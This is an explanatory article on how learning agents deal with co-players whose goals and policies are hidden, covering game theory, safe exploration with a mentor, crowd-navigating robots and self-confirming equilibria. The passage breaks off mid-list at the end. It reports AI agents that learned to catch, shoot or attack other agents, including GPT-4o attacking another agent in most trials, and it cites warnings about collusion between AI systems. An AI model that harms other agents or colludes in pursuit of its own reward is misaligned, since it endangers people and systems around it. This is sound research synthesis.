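# Acting safely among other learning agents whose internal states are hidden: avoiding them or modelling them

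## What does a learner not know about the other agents around it?

In artificial intelligence and game theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Trading programs, delivery robots and human drivers are agents, and most of them act among other agents. A trading program's earnings depend on what other traders do, and a driver's wait at a junction depends on the other cars. An agent that improves its behaviour with experience is a learner. A learner can watch what other learners do but cannot see why they do it, and their behaviour may change in response to its own.

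A learner that cannot see the internal states of the agents around it has two broad ways to cope. It can keep its distance and accept a modest result that the others cannot spoil, or it can build a model to predict their behaviour and try to benefit from interacting with them, at the risk that the model is wrong. No single named theory covers this choice. Game theory supplies the definitions of a safe result and of a good response to another agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial, error and reward, supplies many of the algorithms and experiments. Robotics and the theory of Bayesian agents, which hold probabilities over hypotheses and revise them as evidence comes in, also contribute. Here, a *co-player* is another agent whose actions affect the learner's results, whether it is friendly, hostile or indifferent. An *adaptive agent* is one whose behaviour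 changes with its experience, including its experience of the learner.

The choice between avoiding other agents and modelling them matters for AI because developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The failures they expect are miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion where cooperation is unwanted, as in a market. Making each system safe separately does not remove these failures, because two systems that serve their own users faithfully can still clash if the users' interests diverge. Hammond and colleagues leave open how likely or severe such failures are, and they call for new methods to find out.

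### The partially observable stochastic game

The standard model of this situation is the partially observable stochastic game. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, write it as a tuple ⟨I, S, b⁰, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩, with these parts:

- I is a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n.
- S is a finite set of states, each a full description of the surroundings at one moment.
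- b⁰ gives the probability of each starting state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from every agent makes up a joint action, a.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive. One observation for every agent makes up a joint observation, o.
- P(s′, o | s, a) is the probability that joint action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ and produces joint observation o.
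- Rᵢ(s, a) is the reward, a single number, that agent i receives for joint action a in state s.

In each round, all agents act at once, the state changes, and each agent gets its own reward and observation. Agent i's observations so far form its history, hᵢ. Its *policy* πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after each possible history. In a given game, the agents' policies together determine agent i's expected return, Uᵢ, which is its expected total reward, often with later rewards counting for less.

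Simpler models are special cases of the partially observable stochastic game. With one agent, the game becomes an ordinary decision problem under partial observation. If every agent sees the state and everyone's actions, it becomes a fully observable stochastic game. Whether the agents cooperate or compete depends entirely on how their reward functions relate.

A learner may not know what the other agents did, let alone why they did it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a learner's observations need not include the other agents' actions. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of robot soccer, where a robot may see the whole field but still have to infer a pass between two opponents from the ball's path. Similarly, traders in a market all see the prices but not each other's orders.

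Game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning start from opposite assumptions about how much agents know about the game itself. Game theorists usually assume that every agent knows all the game's components, including everyone's reward function. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, as Albrecht and colleagues describe it, an agent typically starts without knowing the others' reward functions or even its own, and learns about rewards only as they arrive. The learner here is closer to the reinforcement-learning case. It may well know its own goals, but it has no direct access to those of the other agents.

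### Four things that may be hidden

A co-player's *hidden internal state* is everything that drives its behaviour but that the learner cannot observe. It can be divided into four parts. The co-player's goal corresponds to its reward function Rⱼ. Its beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to things it cannot see, such as the state of the world and the learner's intentions. Its policy πⱼ is the rule by which it currently acts, and its learning rule is the procedure that updates that policy from experience. Only the goal appears in the tuple above. The beliefs depend on the co-player's observations and prior assumptions, and the policy and learning rule are not part of the game's definition.

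Suppose that a learner, itself a warehouse robot, has met two other robots, A and B, at a narrow doorway twenty times each. Both backed off every time. Their records are identical, and yet they could differ in any of the four respects:

- **Goal.** A earns reward for every delivery in the building, B only for its own. B has backed off because a blocked doorway would have cost it more than a short wait. Give B an urgent load and it may push through.
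- **Beliefs.** Both care only about their own deliveries, but A takes the learner for a heavy machine that cannot brake, while B expects it to brake but also to report any obstruction. If A once sees the learner stop short, its reason for backing off is gone. B's reason remains.
- **Policy.** A backs off always. B backs off until another robot blocks its way, and from then on never again. The learner has not yet blocked anyone.
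- **Learning rule.** Both now follow the policy "always back off". A's software is frozen, while B's tries small variations every night and keeps those that shorten its trips.

The distinction between a policy and a learning rule is partly a matter of convention. A policy that covered every history in a robot's working life would already include whatever the robot is going to learn. In practice, researchers use "policy" for behaviour that stays fixed over one stretch of play, and "learning rule" for how the policy is revised from the data collected. The distinction is useful because a learner can know B's current policy exactly and still mispredict B next month, when B's learning rule has changed that policy.

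Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the difference in policy with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two agents each either cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −3. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. One possible co-player, Coop, always cooperates. Another, Grim, cooperates until the learner defects and then always defects. A learner that always cooperates gets a total of −10 over ten rounds against either of them. If it considered Coop and Grim equally likely at the start, it still does at the end. More rounds of cooperation wouldn't help it tell them apart, because the two policies differ only after the learner defects.

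Coop and Grim are *types*, or hypotheses about a co-player's hidden internal state specific enough to predict its actions. The number of possible types grows very fast with the number of rounds. A co-player with two actions and two possible observations has 2 deterministic plans for one round, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and over two billion for five. When Bernstein and colleagues tested a toy problem of this size, in which two transmitters share one channel, a program that listed every plan ran out of memory after three rounds. Their method, which discards plans that other plans make redundant, got one round further. In their treatment, an agent's belief has to cover combinations of a state of the world and a plan for every other agent, so uncertainty about co-players multiplies uncertainty about the surroundings.

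A learner rarely needs all of this. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) define an agent model as a function that takes part of the interaction history and predicts some property of the other agent: its next action, its goal or plan, its beliefs, or a broad class such as "aggressive". Which property is worth predicting depends on the use. The learner needs only B's next action to get through the doorway today, but B's goal would be more useful for predicting what B does in a new situation. Either prediction can go badly wrong if B's decisions depend on something the learner doesn't record, such as B's battery level. Albrecht and Stone list what the other agent's decisions depend on among the main questions to ask of any modelling method, along with whether the method allows the other agent to change at all.

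### Best response, security level and outside option

Three quantities describe how well the learner can do, and they call for very different amounts of knowledge.

A *best response* is a policy that earns the most against given policies of the others. Writing π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except agent i:

BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max over πᵢ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Here "arg max" means the policy or policies with the highest expected return. To compute a best response, the learner needs the co-players' policies or a good estimate of them. It does not need to know their goals, though these can help it estimate the policies.

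The *security level*, or maximin value, is the most that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

max over πᵢ of [ min over π₋ᵢ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ]

For each of its policies, the agent finds the worst outcome the other agents could cause it, then chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs to know the game and its own rewards to do this, but nothing about the other agents.

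In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the strategy that guarantees an agent its security level can differ from the best response to a particular opponent. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, an agent that picks each move with equal probability has an expected score of 0 against any opponent, and 0 is its security level. Against an opponent that always plays Rock, the best response is Paper, which scores 1 every time, but Paper scores −1 if the opponent plays Scissors instead. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two strategies are the same, because defecting is the best response to either action and also guarantees at least −3, while cooperating risks −5.

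The security level is calculated from the worst case, whether or not co-players are likely to cause it. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent has every reason to cause the worst case. In other games, a co-player might have to ruin itself to hurt the learner that much, so the security level can be a very pessimistic forecast, though it is still a valid guarantee.

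The *outside option* is what the learner gets if it does not interact. The partially observable stochastic game has no separate symbol for it, but one can model it as an action whose consequences for the learner do not depend on what other agents do. Staying off the motorway, for example, keeps a car safe from motorway drivers. If such an action exists and is always available, the learner's security level is at least the return from taking it. In practice, other agents can often still affect a learner that takes its outside option. A trader who stops trading still holds assets whose prices other traders move.

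### Three attitudes to a co-player

One approach is to treat co-players as part of the environment. In reinforcement learning this is called independent learning: each agent learns from its own observations, actions and rewards and ignores the other agents. The co-players' policies are averaged into the apparent probabilities of what follows each of the learner's actions, so a robot at the doorway would learn "the way clears when I approach" much as it learns that its wheels slip on wet concrete. The method takes little computation and is sound while the co-players' policies stay fixed. When they change, the learner faces *non-stationarity*, which means its surroundings begin to respond differently to the same actions.

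A learner can also guard against its co-players by choosing the policy that does best in the worst case. Early chess programs worked this way, but Albrecht and Stone explain that researchers came to want more because real players make mistakes and have habits, and a program that knows them can beat the worst-case result. Albrecht and colleagues report an experiment in a simplified grid version of soccer. Minimax Q-learning, which assumes a worst-case opponent, learned a generally robust policy, but when it trained against a hand-built opponent it failed to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. Plain independent learning did better against the same opponent. The comparison covers one small game and one scripted opponent that did not learn, so it illustrates that guarding against the worst case can reduce performance, but doesn't measure by how much in general.

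The remaining approach is to model the other agents by predicting what they will do from what they have done, then playing a best response to that prediction. Albrecht and colleagues compared a simple version of this with independent learning in a foraging task on an 11-by-11 grid, where two agents had to collect two items, one of which they could lift only together. Averaged over fifty training runs, the agents with models settled on the optimal joint behaviour after about 500,000 steps, a real but modest gain over the independent learners, which took about 600,000. Both agents in each run used the same algorithm, and neither could finish the task alone, so the result concerns how quickly willing partners coordinate. It has little bearing on a partner that may try to exploit the learner.

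### A running example

A much smaller game keeps only what the choice between avoiding and modelling turns on. Each round the learner may stay out or meet a partner. The partner is of one of two types, cooperative or exploitative, and the learner cannot tell which by looking. The learner's payoffs are:

| | Partner is cooperative | Partner is exploitative |
|---|---|---|
| Learner stays out | 1 | 1 |
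| Learner meets the partner | 3 | −4 |

The learner assigns probability q to the partner being cooperative and 1 − q to its being exploitative. The partner's payoffs are left out because the learner does not know them. The partner is one type or the other, and q describes only what the learner has reason to think about its type. Two learners with different experience may therefore hold different values of q for the same partner.

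## Why might a learner choose to stay away from other agents?

Several lines of reasoning lead a learner to stay out in the running example when the odds are poor. As the odds improve, these lines of reasoning lead to different choices.

### The odds may be too poor

A learner that maximises its expected payoff compares the certain 1 with the average result of a meeting:

3q − 4(1 − q) = 7q − 4

This exceeds 1 only if q is above 5/7 (about 71%). At q = 0.6 the partner is probably cooperative, but a meeting is worth only 0.2 on average, so even a risk-neutral learner does better to stay out. Compared with staying out, a good meeting gains 2 and a bad one loses 5, so meeting is worthwhile only if good meetings are more than two and a half times as likely as bad ones. If the payoff from being exploited were −1 instead of −4, the threshold would fall to one half.

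The calculation covers a single round. Later rounds can lower the threshold, because a learner that discovers a cooperative partner can meet it again, but they can also raise it if the harm is permanent. Suppose the learner faces a new partner in each of ten rounds, and being exploited once leaves it with a payoff of zero in every later round. If it meets the first partner and stays out of the other nine rounds, its expected total is 12q − 4(1 − q), compared with 10 if it stays out of all ten. Meeting the first partner is then the better choice only if q exceeds 7/8.

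### The learner may want a guarantee

The worst payoff is −4 from meeting and 1 from staying out, so a maximin learner stays out whatever q is. Randomising doesn't help, because a learner that meets with probability p has a worst expected payoff of 1 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero. Its security level is therefore 1, the value of its outside option.

At q = 0.99 a meeting is worth 2.93 on average, so the maximin learner gives up almost two points a round to avoid a 1% risk. That may be reasonable if the learner has no grounds for assuming any particular q, or if the partner gains by hurting it. But such pessimism has a poor record as a general habit. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) mentions 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did a reinforcement learner more harm than good.

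### The learner may not trust its estimate of the odds

Suppose the learner has met only a few partners like this one, and its evidence fits any q between 0.6 and 0.9. The learner is unsure of the probabilities as well as the outcome, which economists call ambiguity. One cautious rule is to judge each option by the least favourable value in the range. A meeting is then worth 7 × 0.6 − 4 = 0.2, and the learner stays out. If it had used the midpoint of 0.75, it would have valued the meeting at 1.25 and gone ahead.

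Under this rule, the learner meets the other agent only if the lowest q in its range exceeds 5/7. If the range is 0 to 1, it behaves like the maximin learner, and if the range is a single number, it maximises expected payoff. If the range narrows from 0.6–0.9 to 0.74–0.76, the learner switches from staying away to meeting, even though the midpoint is still 0.75. More evidence would narrow the range, but a learner that always stays away never collects any.

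The advice depends heavily on how wide the range is, and the rule itself doesn't settle that.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter derive the set of possibilities to guard against from the agent's own beliefs. Their agent starts with a list of world-models. Each is a hypothesis about the environment that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the agent's next action and everything that has happened so far. At every step the agent does the following:

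1. It updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule, so that models which predicted the latest observations well gain weight.
2. It ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a fixed number β, such as 0.95. Call the kept set M.
3. For every policy π, it finds the model ν in M under which that policy would earn least.
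4. It chooses the policy whose worst result is best.

Writing V(π, ν) for the expected discounted reward of policy π in world ν, the choice is:

arg max over π of [ min over ν in M of V(π, ν) ]

The running example has two world-models, one with a cooperative partner and one with an exploitative partner. With β at 0.95, the agent keeps both unless one is more than 95% probable. In a single round, it therefore chooses on its own to meet the partner only if q exceeds 0.95, well above the expected-value learner's threshold of 5/7.

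The same example shows a weakness of the pessimistic agent, which drops the exploitative hypothesis altogether at q = 0.96 and would do so even if being exploited meant losing 1,000 instead of 4. An expected-value learner would still count a 4% chance of that loss. When the stakes are high, β therefore needs to be very close to 1. A low β can even make the "pessimistic" agent less cautious than the expected-value learner. With β at 0.6 and q at 0.65, for example, it meets the partner while the expected-value learner stays out.

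An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a human or a policy known to be safe. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor's policy, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible. A mentor might meet a partner that the agent would have avoided, and the agent then learns from the result.

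Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually performs at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent will never be the first to cause such an event. The designers don't have to describe the event or even know that it would be bad.

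The proof uses a world-model that matches the true world exactly until the event occurs and predicts zero reward from then on. Before the event, both models make the same predictions, so this model's probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent keeps it in M. Any action that would trigger the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either picks something else or asks the mentor. The protection lasts for the agent's whole life with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the probability that the agent gave the true world at the start.

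These results hold for an idealised agent whose hypotheses include the true world. No real computer could keep track of all the hypotheses unless the list were very simple. The results on reward and on asking the mentor also hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that is.

The theory concerns unknown environments in general, so applying it to co-players means treating them as part of the environment. This requires further assumptions. The agent's hypotheses must include a correct account of how the co-players act and learn. The framework allows this, since a world-model may depend on the whole history, but it is hard to write down enough hypotheses to include the correct one when a co-player is also modelling the agent. The mentor must also know how to deal with the co-players safely. Finally, the theorem limits only what the agent itself causes. A co-player can still attack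 an agent that has done nothing new, and a co-player whose hidden state has changed may respond badly to an action that has long been harmless.

Later work suggests that the mentor is hard to do without when mistakes are irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner whose payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. They show that in general any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for ever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn, the learner's shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts as usual in states close to ones it has asked about before and asks for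 help elsewhere. Other agents can undermine this rule, because a doorway looks equally familiar whether the robot on the other side will back off or push through.

### From hostile to friendly surroundings

So far q has been a fixed number, but a partner's behaviour may depend on what it expects the learner to do. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, describe this dependence with a single parameter, also written β but unrelated to Cohen and Hutter's. In their model the environment has a baseline probability Q(z) for each of its actions z. It also has some knowledge of the learner's policy, perhaps from past experience or from spying, and shifts its probabilities in response:

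P(z) is proportional to Q(z) × exp(β × U(z))

U(z) is the learner's expected payoff if the environment does z. When β is zero, the environment keeps to its baseline. A positive β makes it favour actions that help the learner, and a negative β makes it favour actions that hurt the learner. The further β is from zero, the more strongly the environment reacts.

Ortega and Legg illustrate the idea with two-armed bandits, simple gambling machines on which the learner pulls one of two arms and just one arm holds a reward of 1. The baseline puts the reward behind the first arm 40% of the time. A learner can toss a fair coin before each of 1,000 pulls, or it can pull the first arm 500 times and then the second arm 500 times. Their formula gives these average rewards:

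| Bandit | β | Coin tosses | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The learner uses each arm about equally often in both cases, so the differences come entirely from how predictable it is. Being predictable helps the learner with a friendly bandit and harms it with an adversarial one.

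In the running example, the formula can also favour avoiding the partner only some of the time. Suppose the partner chooses afresh each round whether to cooperate, with a baseline probability of 0.9, and is mildly adversarial, with β at −0.2. If the learner always meets it, the probability of cooperation falls to about 0.69 and a meeting is worth 0.83, which is less than staying out is worth. If the learner meets it in a random half of the rounds, the probability falls only to about 0.82, and the learner does better, averaging 1.36 a round. As β becomes more negative, the partner punishes even rare meetings, and the best policy approaches that of the maximin learner. With a friendly partner, meetings make cooperation more likely. If the baseline is 0.6 and β is 0.1, always meeting raises the probability of cooperation to 0.75, just enough to make meetings worthwhile.

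Ortega and Legg also suggest that a learner may assume an adversarial environment to make up for its ignorance. For example, an agent trained in a simulator can treat the differences between the simulator and reality as if an opponent had chosen them. This resembles the cautious choice of q under ambiguity. But the model covers only a single decision, and a learner that assumes the wrong β will be too wary or too trusting.

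In another experiment, the bandit had four arms, and the arms with higher average payoffs were also less variable. When the bandit was indifferent, the best choice was the arm with the highest average payoff. When it was friendly enough, the best choice was a more variable arm, because a friendly environment can more easily shift a variable payoff in the learner's favour. A learner may therefore have reason to seek out unpredictable payoffs when it expects the environment to be friendly.

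### Does disliking surprise lead to avoidance?

Other agents are among the least predictable things in a learner's surroundings, so a learner rewarded for avoiding surprise might keep away from them. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng et al., 2019) describes such a learner. It estimates the probability of each state from the states it has visited so far in the episode, and its reward for entering a state is the logarithm of that probability. Familiar states therefore give higher rewards than unfamiliar ones, and the agent needs no other reward.

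The goal of reducing surprise sometimes led the agent to avoid others. In a maze with pursuing enemies, it learned to reach a safe room that they couldn't enter. Getting there meant more surprise at first, because the doors moved between episodes, and the agent found the room only after the researchers added a bonus for exploring. In scenarios from the video game *Doom*, however, the same goal led the agent to shoot the enemies as well as dodge their fireballs.

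Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) found an even clearer case of removal in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They put an agent on a grid with butterflies that moved at random. The agent that minimised surprise learned to catch them, although it received no reward for the catches themselves, because a caught butterfly can't turn up in new places and the grid becomes more predictable. An agent that maximised surprise learned to leave the butterflies alone. In a static maze, the surprise-minimising agent stood still.

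Whether an agent flees others or catches them may depend on what it can see. In the butterfly experiment, the agent saw the whole map, so a distant butterfly was as surprising as a near one, and moving away would have achieved little. In the haunted maze, the agent saw only part of its surroundings, and the safe room kept the enemies out. Distance reduces surprise only if it hides the other agents or stops them from having an effect. Otherwise, an agent that dislikes surprise has a motive to catch, disable or control them.

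Caution about harm, unlike aversion to surprise, distinguishes between partners that are equally unpredictable. In the running example, a partner that is 90% likely to be cooperative is as unpredictable as one that is 90% likely to be exploitative, but a meeting is worth 2.3 on average with the first and −3.3 with the second. A learner that cared only about surprise would treat the two alike, and it would not avoid a partner certain to exploit it, because the outcome would be predictable. The experiments don't show how such a learner treats an adaptive co-player, because the butterflies neither learned nor resisted.

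### Agents that learned avoidance in training

Avoidance has also appeared in agents that nobody designed to be cautious. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that the AI company DeepMind trained on a vast range of automatically generated games in three-dimensional virtual worlds. In a test of whether the agents learned to stay out of each other's way, one player earned reward for placing either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the other needed the yellow sphere on a grey floor. The spheres were equally far away and all the floors were in view, so the first player's only evident reason to take the purple sphere was to avoid a struggle over the yellow one.

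The researchers saved 13 copies of the agent, one after every 10 billion steps of training, and played every copy against itself and every other, which gave 169 pairings. According to their appendix, each pairing played 1,000 episodes in a single world, although their general description of such tests mentions 1,000 different worlds per pairing. Agents with more training chose the sphere that caused no conflict more often, but did not necessarily earn more on average. Against a copy of itself, an agent kept its performance while avoiding conflict more. The least trained copies kept competing for the yellow sphere and earned less and less as their opponents improved.

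The copies had never trained against one another, so the habit must have come from the many different games and co-players they had met before. We can't tell from this result whether the agents predicted a conflict or had learned a simpler rule with the same effect, and one world with two spheres is a narrow test. The agents also hadn't become consistently peaceful. In a version of the game of Chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves as training went on but tended to dominate the least trained copies.

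In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) placed agents in a walled room where they could collect healing items and strike each other at close range. A circular safe zone shrank over time, and agents outside it lost health. Fanti trained agents for 10 million steps in each of several versions of the environment and judged their behaviour partly by watching it.

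Whether two agents fought depended on the rules. When each agent earned 1 for every step it stayed alive and the episode ran until both were dead, the agents struck each other whenever they came within range. In two other versions, the episode ended as soon as only one agent was left, and the agents learned to hold back when the opponent was in range. One simple explanation is that killing the opponent ended the episode, so the survivor could earn no more reward. These "pacifist" agents avoided fighting but did not run from each other.

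In most versions with two teams of two, by contrast, the agents often spread out to different corners of the room, sometimes ignoring the safe zone, and struck opponents that came near. Fanti suggests they had learned that standing close to others was dangerous, since a blow did far more damage than a short time outside the zone. This explanation is tentative, and spreading out may have been a mistake, since the teams' rewards fell later in training.

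More recent experiments also show behaviour that varies with the setting. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), a test of aggression under scarcity, the language model GPT-4o attacked another agent in 83% of trials under the default prompt and 17% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) tested avoidance more directly, with two reinforcement learners that had to cross paths on a grid without getting in each other's way. Although the rules were the same for both, one always behaved aggressively and the other learned to work around it.

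## What does staying away cost?

In the running example, staying out earns 1 point a round and meeting a cooperative partner earns 3, so a learner that stays out gives up 2 points whenever its partner would have cooperated. The real loss can be larger, because the example assumes that the learner can stay out, and some agents have to work in a crowd. The example also leaves out what the learner fails to find out by staying away, and how other agents treat a learner they know to be cautious.

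### The freezing robot problem

A robot that carries trays across a busy canteen can't do its job without going near people. Its most cautious option is to keep a safe distance from everyone on the way, but in a dense crowd this can stop it from moving at all. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planning software classes every path forward as unsafe, and the robot either stops or makes pointless evasive moves.

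The software typically predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds, marks out a region around each prediction that probably contains the person, and searches for a path that misses all the regions. The regions grow the further ahead it predicts, because people may change speed or direction at any moment and the possible changes add up. Suppose two people are walking towards the robot three metres apart, and the region around each grows by half a metre in radius for every second of prediction. The gap between the regions starts at three metres and shrinks by a metre per second, so a robot that will reach the pair in three seconds finds no way between them. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) explain in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* that in a dense crowd the regions together block every path. A stuck robot can also lose track of where it is, they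 write, because the people around it hide the landmarks it uses to find its position and it can't move to a place with a better view.

The obvious remedy is to predict each person more accurately, so that the regions stay small. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows why this works only while the crowd is sparse. Write r for the robot's path, f₁ to fₙ for the paths of the n people, and z for what the robot has observed so far. The planner looks for the path r with the lowest expected cost:

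J(r) = ∫ c(r, f₁, …, fₙ) p(f₁, …, fₙ | z) df₁ … dfₙ

The cost c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. If the robot could foresee every person's path exactly, the integral would reduce to the cost of r among n fixed paths. Even then, each extra person would take up more of the room, so the cost of the best remaining path would rise with n, and at some density no acceptable path would be left. Uncertainty about people's paths makes this worse.

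The fault lies in the term p(f₁, …, fₙ | z), which doesn't contain r, so the planner assumes that people will walk the same way whatever the robot does. "Perfect" prediction here means knowing the paths they would take if that were true. Real pedestrians make room for one another. A robot that doesn't expect people to part goes all the way around a group walking shoulder to shoulder towards it. In one of Trautman's canteen runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

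Trautman considers two ways of putting the robot's influence into the prediction. One is to predict how the crowd will react to each path the robot might take, on the assumption that people always give way. He rejects this because it would produce a pushy and possibly dangerous robot. His own method treats the robot as one more pedestrian and predicts everyone's path together. It starts from a separate prediction for each, then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair of walkers at each moment:

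1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between two walkers, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the walkers would be in the same place, about 0.4 if they would be h apart, and almost 1 if they would be 3h apart. The most probable combinations of paths are therefore ones in which everyone, including the robot, bends their path a little. If one person keeps walking straight ahead, the new observations outweigh the assumption of cooperation and the robot goes around.

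In a later field test at a Caltech dining hall, Trautman compared several methods over 488 runs at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the fullest version of the joint model did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation from people behaved unsafely more than three times as often, perhaps because sudden evasive moves are dangerous in a crowd. A simpler planner that only reacted to people nearby couldn't cope with more than 0.55 people per square metre. These results come from a single dining hall, where overhead cameras tracked the pedestrians, and Trautman invented the method that performed best.

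Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, also argue that a robot in a dense crowd will find no feasible path unless it assumes that people will cooperate. They object that Trautman's hand-written avoidance factor may make a robot move in ways that people find odd, so their model instead learns how pedestrians interact from recordings. They tested how well the model predicted recorded crowds, but not how people would respond to a robot that used it.

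The best defence of caution is that a robot can keep its distance earlier. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that identifies pedestrians likely to cross in front of the robot, predicts where they will be a short time later, and draws the smallest convex shape containing those positions. The robot then turns by the smallest angle that clears the shape. The system doesn't assume that people will make way. In difficult scenarios, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods and up to 50% more successful runs.

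This weakens the case against caution in moderate crowds, but not in the densest ones. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues designed their method for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and they accept that beyond a certain density, freezing is hard to rule out unless people cooperate. Their method also ran on top of a collision-avoidance policy that another group had trained by reinforcement learning, and they note that such policies can learn cooperation implicitly. The complete system may therefore rely on people's cooperation more than its design suggests.

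### Fears that nothing corrects

A robot that stops for every crowd only sees how people walk around it while it is stationary. It never sees how they would respond if it edged forward, so it can't learn that it is being too cautious.

Anyone who repeats what went well and drops what went badly will collect less evidence about the options that went badly, including those that were merely unlucky. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described this pattern in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

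The running example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each of many learners meets a new partner every round, from a population in which 80% are cooperative. A meeting is worth 7 × 0.8 − 4 = 1.6 on average, so every learner would do well to keep meeting partners. But none of them knows the 80%. Each starts as if it had already met eight partners, six of them cooperative, and updates the fraction of cooperative partners after every meeting. It keeps meeting partners as long as that fraction is above 5/7, or about 0.714.

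One learner in five meets an exploitative partner in the first round. Its estimate falls to 6/9, or 0.67, and it stops meeting partners for good. Another 16% have one good meeting and then a bad one, which leaves their estimate at 7/10, and they stop too. By the end of the fifth round, about 43% of the learners have stopped, though none has miscalculated. Nearly all the lasting mistakes are overcautious, because a learner whose estimate is too high keeps meeting partners and the results bring it down, while one whose estimate is too low gets no new results that could raise it.

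Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but has a drawback. A learner that started as if it had met 80 partners, 60 of them cooperative, would give up at the start only if its first four partners were all exploitative, which almost never happens when 80% of partners are cooperative. But in a population of exploiters, this learner would lose 4 points in each of four rounds, while the quicker learner would stop after one.

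There are two good defences of the learners that quit. If a bad meeting does permanent harm, stopping early may be right even when the estimate is probably too low. And quitting completely prevents a learner from correcting that estimate only if meetings are its sole source of evidence. A learner that can watch its partners deal with others keeps learning at little risk, although those partners may treat it differently.

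Two agents can also keep each other in the trap. Suppose two cooperative agents both face the payoffs of the running example, and each thinks the other is equally likely to be cooperative or exploitative. Either could start a meeting, but at q = 0.5 a meeting has an expected payoff of −0.5, so both stay out. Each then earns the 1 point it expected, so neither sees any evidence against its beliefs, even though each earns 2 points a round less than it would if they met.

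Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Drew Fudenberg and David Levine set out in 1993. Each agent plays a best response to its beliefs, which fit everything it observes but may be wrong about situations that never arise. Nash equilibrium is stricter, because each agent's policy must be a best response to the others' actual policies. The two cooperative agents are not in a Nash equilibrium, because either would gain by starting a meeting.

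An agent that always stays out can't learn whether its partner is cooperative or exploitative, however carefully it reasons. A Bayesian learner changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they predict different observations. Staying out yields a reward of 1 with either type of partner, so a learner that starts at q = 0.5 and always stays out is still at 0.5 after a million rounds.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved an extreme version of this in 2015. They studied AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and plans perfectly according to its beliefs. Take any computable policy, such as "never approach another agent". Leike and Hutter construct starting beliefs, which they call a dogmatic prior, that make AIXI stick to it:

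1. Add a world-model that makes the same predictions as the agent's original beliefs for as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, this world-model predicts zero reward for the rest of time.
2. Give this world-model probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, and leave the remaining ε to the original beliefs.
3. Scale rewards so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. Departing from the policy is then worth at most ε.
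4. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. Following the policy never tests the new world-model, so its probability doesn't fall.

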